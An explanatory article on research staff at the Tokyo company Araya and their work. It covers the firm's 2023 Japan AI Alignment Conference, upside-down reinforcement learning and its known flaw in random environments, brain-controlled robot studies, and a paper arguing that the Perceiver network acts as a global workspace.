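# Araya's research staff: Kai Arulkumaran, Arthur Juliani, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and their colleagues

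## The researchers, their time at Araya and their part in Japan's alignment community

Araya Inc. is a Tokyo company that sells artificial intelligence and neurotechnology (tools that read or influence brain activity). The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai founded it in December 2013, and by mid-2026 it had about a hundred employees. Araya also runs a research division, whose members have included Kai Arulkumaran, who works on reinforcement learning and brain-controlled robots; Arthur Juliani, who studied consciousness and neural networks; and Martin Biehl and Manuel Baltieri, who work on the mathematics of what makes a system an agent.

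In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People usually describe such a system as having beliefs and goals. One way to build an agent is reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions by rewarding their results. For example, a program playing a game becomes more likely to choose moves that led to points. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Araya's best-documented contribution to alignment is a conference it hosted in March 2023, and of the four researchers, only Baltieri has a clear record of taking part in the field.

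### Why the company did research

According to *Ryota Kanai* (2025), a short biography from the Geneva science foundation GESDA, Kanai took a doctorate at Utrecht in 2005 on how people process visual information, did research at the California Institute of Technology and University College London, and became an associate professor at the University of Sussex. He has worked full time at Araya since 2015.

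The company's products are far removed from that background. They include camera systems that inspect factory goods and construction machines that drive themselves, according to Araya's recruiting notice *Intern (HCI)*. In slides from about 2020, *レジリエントな非接触社会実現に向けて* ("Towards a resilient contact-free society"), Kanai addressed why such a firm would employ people to think about consciousness. The slides present the company as a test of the hypothesis that basic research and commerce both gain when one organisation joins them.

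In business, Kanai bet that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would be the next kind of AI to make money after ordinary image recognition, with self-driving construction machines and air-conditioning control among the early uses. In research, he bet that consciousness makes intelligence more general by letting it reuse existing knowledge, and that engineers can build this function into a machine. He also expected that methods borrowed from AI would finally make brain-machine interfaces practical. Arulkumaran's and Juliani's work fits these bets closely. The theory of agents fits them less well, and the slides give no commercial reason for it.

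The founder's slides are a pitch, but a job listing offers some evidence that the company also organises itself this way. The listing, on Araya's vacancies page *Researcher の求人一覧*, describes a product called Arkairos, which gathers data on people's inner states, such as concentration or mental load, for factories, robot makers and consumer-goods firms. An executive from the research division sets its specifications, and the listing offers sales staff the chance to learn directly from the researchers. This supports the claim that research feeds the business. It is little evidence of whether the business pays for the research, because public grants have covered part of the cost throughout.

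The earliest of these grants on record funded a project on artificial consciousness, which Kanai led from October 2015 to March 2021 under CREST, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. In *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations*, Kanai proposed to "create artificial systems that have conscious experience, intention and will". Kanai's final report, *神経科学の公理的計算論と工学の構成論の融合による人工意識の構築とその実生活空間への実装*, lists more modest results, including a theory, a faster algorithm and software agents that explore out of built-in curiosity.

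The theory holds that the brain produces consciousness when it generates information from an internal model, including information about situations that are not happening. Under this theory, compressing sensory input into useful features is not enough. Biehl and five others wrote the 2019 paper that proposed it, so Biehl had ties to Kanai by that year.

The algorithm concerned integrated information theory, which measures a system's consciousness by Φ, the amount of information the whole carries beyond its parts. Computing Φ requires finding the way to cut the system into pieces that loses the least information. The number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of units, so researchers had only been able to handle systems of about ten. Kanai's group assumed that the measure is submodular, which means roughly that adding a unit to a larger set makes less difference than adding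 it to a smaller one. Under that assumption, a known method called Queyranne's algorithm finds the best cut quickly, and the group could analyse networks of a hundred units or more. The group also applied its tools to recordings of neural activity in monkeys. This work let people try the theory on real data, though it doesn't settle whether Φ measures consciousness.

Masafumi Oizumi, who worked on these algorithms, is sometimes described as an early Araya scientist, but Kanai's final report lists Oizumi as an associate professor at the University of Tokyo and an outside collaborator.

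Since 2020 Kanai has also managed a project on AI-assisted brain-machine interfaces within Moonshot, a Japanese government programme for ambitious research. Moonshot financed the reinforcement learning team. Junichi Chikazoe, a team leader in the research division, holds a smaller grant of 18.33 million yen for 2024 to 2027, listed in KAKEN, the national grants database, as *Elucidation of the operational principles of the brain*. Some of the division's better-known members have left, but Araya was still recruiting in 2026. In *Researcher (NeuroAI/Consciousness)*, it advertised for several people to work on consciousness and on large models trained to decode brain signals.

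### Who worked there, and when

The dates below vary in reliability. "Documented" means the person or an employer stated the fact. "Inferred" means it follows from an affiliation or author list on a paper, which can lag behind a job change by months.

| Researcher | Role at Araya | Dates at Araya | Field | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Arulkumaran | Research team lead, reinforcement learning | In post September 2024 (documented); left by May 2026 (inferred); start unknown | Reinforcement learning, brain-controlled robots | Sakana AI, Tokyo, May 2026 (inferred) |
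| Arthur Juliani | Leader of two research projects | Around 2022 (inferred) | Consciousness and neural networks | Postdoctoral researcher, Microsoft Research, New York (documented, but perhaps out of date) |
| Martin Biehl | Researcher; exact title unknown | From 2019 or earlier to about December 2021 (inferred) | Theory of agents | Senior research scientist, Cross Labs, on a project that ended in July 2024 (documented) |
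| Manuel Baltieri | Researcher, then chief researcher | From November 2021; chief researcher from October 2022 (both documented) | Theory of agents | Chief researcher at Araya, November 2023 (documented) |

Baltieri's entry is the most reliable because it draws on a full CV. The CV lists a 2019 doctorate from Sussex, on a theory that treats perception and action as a single process of inference, followed by a two-year fellowship at RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute. Kanai, who had taught at Sussex, is one of the CV's referees. Baltieri's first job at Araya, from November 2021 to September 2022, was the fairly practical one of getting large language models to write and understand computer programs. After a promotion to chief researcher in October 2022, Baltieri turned to category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as a language for describing how agents and their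 environments interact. This is one of the clearest cases of the company paying for theory with no product in view. The CV gives no end date for the post, and its latest dated entry is from November 2023.

Biehl probably left Araya in late 2021 or in 2022. A paper from December 2021 gives Biehl's affiliation as Araya, but *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, Nathaniel Virgo and Biehl's summary of a project that began on 1 November 2021, describes Biehl as a senior research scientist at Cross Labs, the research arm of another Tokyo company, Cross Compass. Both may be correct, since authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, and a project summary may date from well after the project's start. If so, Biehl's time at Araya overlapped with Baltieri's by little more than a year at most, and perhaps hardly at all. The two are also connected through Virgo, who led the project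 with Biehl at the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo and had hosted Baltieri there as a visiting student in the winter of 2017–18. The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity, paid for the project, so Biehl's work on agents after leaving Araya belongs to Cross Labs and its funders.

Juliani's personal website describes leading two projects at Araya on whether current neural networks have the functional properties that leading theories of consciousness call for. Juliani gives no dates for this work, so the estimate in the table is based on a related paper from 2022. Before Araya, Juliani helped found the ML-Agents toolkit at Unity Technologies, a maker of video game software, and ran a reinforcement learning competition that drew hundreds of researchers. The website lists Juliani's current post as a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, using reinforcement learning to model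 mental illness and its treatment. But the newest work listed there is from 2024, and such posts are usually short, so Juliani may well have moved on.

Arulkumaran rose from researcher to team lead at Araya. An undated podcast page, *Kai Arulkumaran on AlphaStar and Evolutionary Computation* (Chauhan), introduces Arulkumaran as a researcher there. By September 2024 Arulkumaran was research team lead, according to *Towards Brain-Controlled Robots* (Arulkumaran, 2024), the notice for a talk at RIKEN. The notice also lists a doctorate in bioengineering from Imperial College London and earlier spells at DeepMind, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft Research, Twitter and NNAISENSE.

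Two papers from 2026 bear on Arulkumaran's departure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), from May, lists Arulkumaran's affiliation and e-mail address at Sakana AI, another Tokyo AI company. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper from a month later, still gives an Araya address for Arulkumaran, but notes that all five authors were with Araya "at the time of this work". The simplest reading is that Arulkumaran moved after the work was done but before the paper came out. No dated announcement has turned up, so the move could have happened any time between late 2024 and the spring of 2026.

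Rousslan Dossa, the robotics paper's second author, was a member of Arulkumaran's team. The phrase about the time of the work applies to every author, so it is not evidence that Dossa has left.

Shuntaro Sasai has been the division's most senior scientist under Kanai, according to *Shuntaro Sasai* on The Org, a commercial directory of company staff whose details need some caution. Sasai reportedly joined in 2020 as a director and chief research officer, after several years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and leads a neurotechnology team that aims at direct communication between brains.

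Hiroaki Hamada, who also publishes as Hiro Taiyo Hamada, is one of Araya's longer-serving researchers. Hamada finished a doctorate in neuroscience at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in 2019, joined Araya's autonomous agent team that August and became a chief researcher in October 2023. Hamada's profile on researchmap, Japan's national directory of researchers, lists Hamada as lead of a "Persona Intelligence Team" as of April 2026. Hamada has also taught AI ethics at Hokkaido University and spoke at an event that the American AI company Anthropic held in Tokyo in June 2025.

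### The 2023 conference and what came of it

Araya contributed to alignment mainly as a host. On 11 and 12 March 2023, it held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in central Tokyo with Conjecture, a London AI safety company. The two organisers wrote on the event's website that safety research in Japan and the West had developed mostly independently, and that the conference would bring researchers from both together. They expected 30 to 40 people from Japanese universities and laboratories, OpenAI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early Californian centre of alignment research.

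Before the event, the best outcome the organisers hoped for was a conversation about alignment in Japan that would continue without them. More realistically, they hoped to meet two or three able researchers who wanted to work on the problem directly. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from advanced AI, covered the costs and some of the travel. The two companies met weekly during about three months of preparation.

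The first day was meant to establish common ground. It opened with a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, followed by an introduction to alignment and a survey of Japanese safety research. On the second day the participants chose the topics. Kanai offered a session on consciousness and intelligence, and others spoke about AI sentience, the governance of advanced AI and the arguments for expecting AI systems to become misaligned. The afternoon was for concrete research proposals, careers and funding.

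Sixty-five people took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. The organisers had to turn some applicants away. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend, and they rated meeting people as its most valuable part. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they now knew more about alignment. When asked how the event had changed their thinking, most respondents expressed urgency and concern and wanted to direct their research towards alignment. Western participants tended to find the conference less useful, and one got nothing out of it.

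The hosts collected these answers from their own guests, most of whom had come because the subject already interested them, so what people did later is better evidence. Several participants set up a Slack channel for alignment in Japan, which soon had nearly 150 members, more than twice the number who had attended. Some people began translating alignment texts into Japanese, and Conjecture opened talks with two researchers about possible projects. Two is roughly the number the organisers had called realistic, though these were only talks about possible research.

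The organisers reported two problems. RIKEN had a large event of its own on the same weekend, which they discovered only after sending out invitations, and several RIKEN researchers who had shown interest did not attend. The more serious problem was that some Japanese participants found the arguments hard to follow. The organisers attributed this to differences in language and in basic assumptions about what AI is. They pointed to Japan's general optimism about technology and, more speculatively, to Buddhist and Shinto ideas that might lead people to expect a superintelligent machine to be conscious and benevolent by default. The survey results they published do not test that explanation. Their remedy was to use fewer technical terms and rewrite the introduction.

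They wrote that they could not tell from the evidence whether the conference had started something lasting. Even if it had, they were unsure that Conjecture was the right organisation to hold the next one.

Araya made the most tangible commitment by hiring at least one researcher to work on alignment full time. The organisers did not say who was hired, but it was very unlikely to be Baltieri, who had joined sixteen months earlier. Kanai and another Araya researcher, Ippei Fujisawa, also have ties to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association for alignment research, though their exact roles there are unconfirmed.

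Baltieri did speak at the conference. The talk, "A relational theory of agency (and goals?)", is missing from the hosts' advance programme, but Baltieri lists it in the CV, and participants could add their own talks on the second day. Baltieri gave two more talks in Oxford in October 2023. One, "Minimal agency", was for a meeting on the foundations of agency and their use in alignment. In the other, for a meeting called "Active Inference meets AI Alignment", Baltieri discussed whether two existing ideas could guide the study of agents. The first is the free energy principle, which describes any system that persists as inferring the causes of what it senses. The second is the internal model principle, a result in control theory that a perfect regulator must contain a model of the disturbances it cancels. All three talks address when it is correct to describe a physical system as having goals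 at all, a question that alignment research can hardly avoid.

There is no known record of alignment activity by Arulkumaran, Juliani or Biehl. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the conference website mentions participants from Araya without naming them all, and any of the three could have attended.

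## Kai Arulkumaran's work on reinforcement learning and brain-controlled robots

At Araya, Arulkumaran worked on upside-down reinforcement learning, a way of training agents, and on robots that people control with their eyes and brain activity. Both rely on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the correct answer.

### How upside-down reinforcement learning works

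Many reinforcement learning programs learn to predict how much reward will follow each action, and then choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Training can be unstable, partly because the program uses its own predictions as targets, so the targets move as it learns. Supervised learning has fixed targets, but it requires the correct action for each situation, whereas a reward only shows how well the chosen action turned out.

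Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, proposed a way around this. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead of a prediction. The program receives a command such as "get 3 points in 3 steps" and learns which action fits it. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. Let the agent act, at random to begin with, and record every state, action and reward.
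2. Label each moment with the return (the total reward still to come) and the horizon (the number of steps left).
3. Train a neural network to predict the recorded action from the state, the return and the horizon.
4. To use the network, give it a desired return and horizon. After each step, subtract the reward just received from the return, and one from the horizon.

Suppose an episode lasts three steps and brings rewards of 1, 0 and 2. At the start, 3 points and 3 steps remain, so the first action gets the label (3, 3). After the first reward, 2 points and 2 steps remain, which gives (2, 2). The second action earns nothing, so the last label is (2, 1). Even a bad episode is useful, because it is a correct example of how to get a low return.

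Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built the first working version. Their program kept only its best episodes in memory and set target returns at or slightly above the average of the best of those, so the targets rose as it improved. It beat two established algorithms at a game based on *Doom*, fell behind one of them at landing a simulated spacecraft, and was much slower than competing algorithms at balancing a double pendulum. The method did particularly well when the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode. The older algorithms slowed down, became unstable or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance. A trained spacecraft agent also obtained returns close to its targets, with a correlation of about 0.98.

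### What the 2022 papers added

Arulkumaran joined this line of work with Schmidhuber, Rupesh Srivastava and Dylan Ashley. In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (February 2022), Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues argued that the same training objective covers several problems that researchers usually treat with separate algorithms. The paper lists Arulkumaran's affiliation as Araya, with a note that part of the work took place at NNAISENSE, a Swiss AI company.

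They tested the idea on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point per time step, up to 500.

| Setting | Change to the method | Test on CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning: the agent gathers its own data | None | Keep the pole up |
| Imitation learning: copy a demonstrator | Leave out the rewards and the desired return | Learn from five perfect episodes |
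| Offline reinforcement learning: learn from fixed recordings | Train without acting | Learn from another agent's 1,000 worst episodes, which averaged 162 points |
| Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: reach a stated goal | Add the goal to the command | Keep the cart near a randomly chosen position |
| Meta reinforcement learning: adapt to new versions of a task | Give the network a memory that includes its last action and reward | Cope with simulation settings that change every episode |

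One network design, with the same training settings throughout, learned in all five cases, which is decent evidence that the unification works in practice as well as in theory. The result doesn't give a reason to prefer the method in any of those cases, since CartPole is a very easy problem and Arulkumaran and colleagues conceded that specialised algorithms might do better. They also left open whether the approach would scale.

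In a companion paper that month, *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) tested richer commands by training agents to get more than, less than or exactly a given return. One test had six levers, where lever 1 always paid 1 point, lever 2 paid 2, and so on. When asked for exactly 4 points, the agent mostly pulled lever 4. When asked for less than 4, it tended to pull lever 3, and when asked for more, it chose the highest-paying levers.

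In CartPole the pattern was nearly the reverse. "More than" produced returns only slightly above the number given, and "less than" produced returns far below it. Ashley and colleagues suspected that the mix of episodes in memory caused the difference. If so, even when an agent obeys a command, its behavior may depend on accidents of its training data.

### Luck and skill

The main objection to upside-down reinforcement learning is that it doesn't separate luck from skill. If one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, the safe action is far better, because the risky one averages only 1. But every recorded episode with a reward of 10 began with the risky action, so an agent asked for 10 will choose it every time, and collecting more data won't change this.

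Asking for 5 would solve the problem here only because the user happens to know the safe action's reward. Even a modest request can go wrong. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, described a game with a safe action that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If past players tried both equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from the gamble. An agent asked for 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and lose 0.17 per game on average.

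The inventors knew about this weakness. Schmidhuber had described the basic algorithm for deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Srivastava and colleagues also warned that their training examples were not optimal when chance played a part. People still used the basic algorithm in random environments, and it often worked.

Repeated rounds of training don't necessarily fix the problem, as Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. Their co-authors included Schmidhuber and Srivastava, who had helped develop the method. The paper's counterexample has two actions and two destinations. In one version, each action leads to its own destination 60% of the time and to the other one 40% of the time. The best agent always takes the action that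 matches the requested destination, and arrives in 60% of trials. But among recorded trips to a given destination, 40% got there by the wrong action. The method copies that mixture, so even an agent that starts with the best policy drops to a 52% success rate after one round and stays there in every later round.

Paster and colleagues proposed a fix called ESPER, which changes the labels. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Another predicts what the environment will do next, and the first learns to choose groups that don't help with this prediction. The groups then reflect what the agent did and carry little information about its luck. Each episode's label is its group's average return. In the example of the 5 and the 10, all the gambling episodes, including the lucky ones, would get the label 1, and the safe episodes would get 5.

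Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on Decision Transformer, a close relative of upside-down reinforcement learning that learns from fixed recordings. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in a gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The gains are large, but ESPER loses some of the simplicity that made the original method attractive.

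In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that, under some conditions, the unrepaired method comes close to the best behaviour when the environment is close enough to deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change in the environment can make performance change abruptly. The proofs cover only small, finite environments with unlimited data, but they are consistent with the method's results in practice, since many popular test environments involve little chance. CartPole is one of them, so Arulkumaran's 2022 experiments were unlikely to expose the problem.

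The newest result suggests a simpler repair. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studied the general method of training agents only on their successful attempts, which is now also common for language models. Russo proved that the exact version of this method never makes an agent worse, as long as the definition of success is faithful to the real objective. One such definition is to scale all returns to between 0 and 1 and use each as the probability of labelling that episode a success.

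In the running example, an episode that earns 10 always counts as a success, one that earns 5 counts half the time, and one that earns nothing never counts. The gamble then succeeds 10% of the time and the safe action 50%. If the agent had tried both equally often, it would learn to choose the safe action 83% of the time after one round of training and 96% after two.

Progress can be very slow when the actions have similar success rates. At 49.5% and 50.5%, one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Counting only high returns as successes can speed up learning, but Russo showed that setting the threshold too high favours erratic actions, which was the original objection. The faithful version also loses the ability to specify a particular return, which was much of the appeal of Schmidhuber's idea. The objection therefore holds against the basic method, including the 2022 version,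 and both repairs have drawbacks.

### Spaceships for a video game

Arulkumaran also worked with Roberto Gallotta and L. B. Soros on software that designs spaceships for the game *Space Engineers*. The software evolves its designs, varying them and keeping those that score well. In *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022), a ship must have all its required parts and no overlapping blocks. Its score depends on how closely its measurements match those of player-built ships. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) added user input so that the software could learn to tailor its designs to different people. Arulkumaran has separately written papers on consciousness with Juliani and Dossa.

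### Controlling robots with gaze and brain signals

Araya's reinforcement learning team built brain-robot interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a robot. The Moonshot programme funded the work under a project called "Internet of Brains". The team intended the interfaces for people with severe paralysis, such as those with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who may be unable to use a joystick or speak.

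The team used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, but the signal is very noisy. In both studies below, users imagined a movement on the left or the right, and a program predicted which side. These predictions are unreliable and give only one left-or-right choice at a time, so they can't steer a robot arm through every motion. The usual solution is shared autonomy, in which the person chooses the task and the robot controls the movements needed to do it.

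*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, January 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work. Thirty healthy adults, in 15 pairs, each controlled a mobile robot in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to serve both partners the right food and drink. One robot could fetch only food and the other only drinks, so in the two less automated modes the partners had to lend each other control.

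In assisted teleoperation, users drove the robot by looking at direction markers, and chose objects by gaze and actions by EEG. Shared autonomy was similar, except that users looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. In full automation, users only picked a meal and a drink by EEG, and the robot did the rest. Users could cancel a wrong EEG choice by clenching their jaw. The robots had learned to handle objects from 70 human demonstrations of each task, using ordinary imitation learning with no desired return in the command.

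| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 482.5 s | 424.8 s | 151.1 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 249.5 s | 142.9 s | 17.1 s |

Full automation was by far the fastest. Participants found it the least tiring and the easiest to use, and most of them preferred it. Its five failures can't have been due to time, so it presumably delivered the wrong item. That is plausible because the EEG program was right only 59% of the time in offline tests, where chance is 50%. Shared autonomy limited the effect of these errors by letting users pick the object with their eyes first.

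The evidence for shared autonomy's two claimed advantages, reliability and the user's sense of control, is weak. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be due to chance. Participants tended to feel more in control under shared autonomy than under full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). On the study's project page, Douglas and colleagues call shared autonomy the "most appreciated balance between effort and efficiency" and credit it with a lower workload. In the paper, however, participants generally preferred full automation, and workload did not differ significantly between shared autonomy and assisted teleoperation.

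The three modes also differed in more than autonomy. Full automation had no gaze selection, and its robot kept retrying after a failed grasp, while in the other modes the user eventually had to repeat the command. Douglas and colleagues acknowledged that a fully automatic mode with gaze selection might have performed as well as shared autonomy, and they did not claim that shared autonomy is better in general. The clearest finding is that step-by-step control with these signals hardly works.

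The team's next system, published by Zhang and colleagues in June 2026, moved from simulation to a real robot arm. The user wears an EEG cap and an augmented-reality headset, which shows labels over a view of the room. When the user looks at an object for three seconds, the system selects it and shows two options beside it, "Place" and "Use". The user imagines pushing with the left arm to choose "Place" or pulling with the right hand to choose "Use". The headset shows the chosen command for five seconds, during which the user can switch to the other option by looking away. The robot then carries out the command. To build its controller, the team took a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements and trained it further on about 90 minutes of their own demonstrations.

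Eighteen healthy participants used the system to drink from a mug and put it away, store a spoon in a drawer, and put a plate in an oven. All of them completed all three tasks, averaging about two minutes per task. The robot failed twice, both times while placing the mug in a rack, and the users sent the command again. The system's average usability score was 76.94 out of 100, which counts as "good" on the standard scale. Participants rated it lowest on whether people could use it without help.

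During the tasks, the system identified the intended action with an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the EEG program alone in offline tests. Zhang and colleagues attributed the improvement to two safeguards. The system acted only after three identical guesses in a row, and users could correct it by looking away, so the 0.86 partly reflects eye tracking. They acknowledged that gaze alone could have handled every input, but kept EEG because earlier research had found that spreading control over several channels reduces effort. They did not test a gaze-only version, so it is unclear how much the brain signals contributed.

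The main limitation of both studies is that every participant was healthy. People with severe paralysis may produce different brain signals, tire sooner or value control more than convenience. Some of the healthy participants already found the cap and headset uncomfortable to wear together. The system still needs a trial with the people it is meant for. Arulkumaran had apparently moved to Sakana AI by the time the June paper appeared.

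## Arthur Juliani's work on consciousness and neural networks

In 2022 Juliani argued that a neural network designed for efficiency already works much like the part of the mind that one leading theory links to consciousness. In a second paper that year, Juliani and colleagues claimed that the abilities behind consciousness also make intelligence more general. The Moonshot programme funded both papers, as well as the brain-controlled robots.

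### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book. It starts from the fact that most of what a brain does is unconscious. People recognise faces and keep their balance without knowing how. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store, the workspace, that the rest of the brain can use. This has four requirements:

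- **Specialised modules:** separate processes, such as vision, hearing and movement, run in parallel.
- **Limited capacity:** the workspace holds far less than the modules produce.
- **Selection:** the modules' outputs compete to get in, and attention helps decide which of them succeed.
- **Broadcast:** whatever gets in becomes available to all the modules.

Suppose a driver hears a siren. Once the sound enters the workspace, the driver can look for the ambulance, slow down and mention it to a passenger, although hearing alone doesn't control any of these actions.

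This theory is about access consciousness, which covers information a person can reason with, report and act on. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences at all. Juliani's papers concern only access consciousness. A network that met every requirement of the theory might still experience nothing, and Juliani did not claim that it would have experiences.

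### The Perceiver as a workspace

DeepMind researchers designed the Perceiver in 2021 to reduce computation. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compare every part of their input with every other part, which takes a lot of computation when the input is large. The Perceiver first compresses the input into a small set of internal vectors (lists of numbers). In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) argued that these vectors function as a global workspace, although the Perceiver's designers did not intend this.

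The Perceiver moves information by attention, which is a matching procedure. The receiving side produces a query, and each possible source offers a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that source's value gets through. At each time step, the network does this in three stages:

1. **Reading in.** The store queries the modules and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. Juliani and colleagues counted this as selection. It also works for any number of modules in any order, which they made a separate requirement because the brain's modules change with the task.
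2. **Processing.** The vectors in the store query one another, which is called self-attention. Juliani and colleagues counted this as manipulating information in working memory. The store also keeps its contents from one step to the next, which they counted as maintaining information.
3. **Reading out.** The output modules query the store. Juliani and colleagues counted this as broadcast.

The first and third stages are called cross-attention, because the queries and the answers come from different places.

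To test whether each part was necessary, the team compared the full network with three cut-down versions. One replaced cross-attention with ordinary network layers, another left out self-attention, and the last lacked both. The networks received sequences of small images, and each quarter of the image served as a separate visual module. The simplest task was to identify the current digit, and the "n-back" task was to identify the digit from two steps earlier. Each task had a version in which the digit moved to a different quarter after training, and another in which a fainter distracting digit appeared.

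In the hardest task, cue-recall, the network saw a symbol for "sum", "minimum" or "maximum", then marks in some of the quarters, then four digits. It had to apply the operation to the digits in the marked quarters. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Task | Full network | No self-attention | No cross-attention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
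| Same, digit moved | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Same, with distractor | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| N-back | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Same, digit moved | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Same, with distractor | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Cue-recall | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Cross-attention clearly matters when the digit moves, but the design nearly guarantees this result, because cross-attention treats the modules as an unordered collection, while the layers that replaced it depend on each input being in a fixed place.

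The case for self-attention is much weaker. The full network coped best with a distractor in the n-back task, but when it only had to name the digit, it did worse with a distractor than the version without self-attention. The cue-recall task should have been decisive because it requires all the abilities at once. Juliani and colleagues report in the text that the full network significantly outperformed the other three, none of which beat chance. But their table gives the version without self-attention the same score as the full network, 0.56, so either the text or the table must be wrong. If the table is right, the experiments don't support the paper's conclusion that a workspace needs both kinds of attention.

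The team also kept the store at one size, so the tests don't show whether limited capacity made any difference.

### The missing broadcast

In 2023 Butlin, Long and others, including Kanai, published a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness. They turned several scientific theories into lists of properties to look for. For global workspace theory, they required specialised modules that can work in parallel, a limited workspace with selective attention, and broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the modules. They also required attention to depend on the system's current state, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another during a complex task.

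They judged that the Perceiver arguably has the first two properties and part of the last. The clearest gap was in broadcast. In the standard Perceiver, each request specifies the kind of output wanted, so only one output module uses the store's contents, and the input modules generally receive nothing back. In the siren example, the driver could report the sound but not use it to decide where to look.

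Juliani's version came slightly closer, because at each step it produced both an answer and a reconstruction of the image. But the paper doesn't describe any way for the store to affect how the network processed the next image, so the objection seems to apply to it too. Kanai signed both documents, which suggests that he, at least, came to accept a stricter standard.

By comparison, the 2023 report found only a weak case that ordinary Transformers have a workspace. Information in a Transformer passes through a series of layers and never returns to an earlier one, so it is hard to say which part would be the workspace and which the modules. Juliani, however, describes the Araya work as including a proposal that the Transformer itself can be understood as a functional workspace, which is a broader claim than the 2022 experiments could support.

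### Consciousness and general intelligence

In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) examined whether consciousness and high intelligence go together, as films about machines often suggest. They used AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its experience, prior knowledge and built-in advantages. By this standard, a program that needs centuries' worth of practice to master a game is not very intelligent.

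They then compared three theories of what consciousness does.

| Theory | What a person is conscious of | Ability it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | The contents of the workspace | Selecting information, holding it in mind and sharing it between modules |
| Information generation theory | What the brain's internal model generates | Imagining situations that are not happening |
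| Attention schema theory | The brain's simplified model of its own attention | Monitoring attention and redirecting it when needs change |

The second is the theory that Kanai, Biehl and others proposed in 2019. Part of its support comes from a patient with brain damage who could not report seeing a slot but could still post a letter through it. The patient failed when researchers removed the slot from view before the attempt. Apparently, the patient could use visual information as it arrived but could not maintain a model of the scene without it.

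The third theory comes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. A person who attends to an apple gets information about the apple. With a model of that attention, they also know that they are looking at it, and can report this and use it to control where they look next.

Juliani and colleagues proposed that the three theories describe parts of one system. An internal model generates possible experiences, a workspace selects and manipulates pieces of them, and an attention schema supervises the workspace. Their main example was mental time travel, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for projecting oneself into a past or imagined future event. They placed it at the top of four levels:

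1. **Direct experience:** learning only from what is happening now.
2. **Replay:** learning from stored past experiences, as many reinforcement learning programs do.
3. **Preplay:** simulating possible futures in a familiar environment, as a rat may do when it pauses at a fork in a maze.
4. **Mental time travel:** simulating unfamiliar environments, tasks and future needs.

Mental time travel links consciousness to intelligence because someone who can imagine an unfamiliar situation in detail can prepare for it without having been there, which should make learning more efficient. Juliani and colleagues expected a system with only the first two parts, the internal model and the workspace, to reach a strong form of preplay but still be poor at preparing for needs it didn't yet have.

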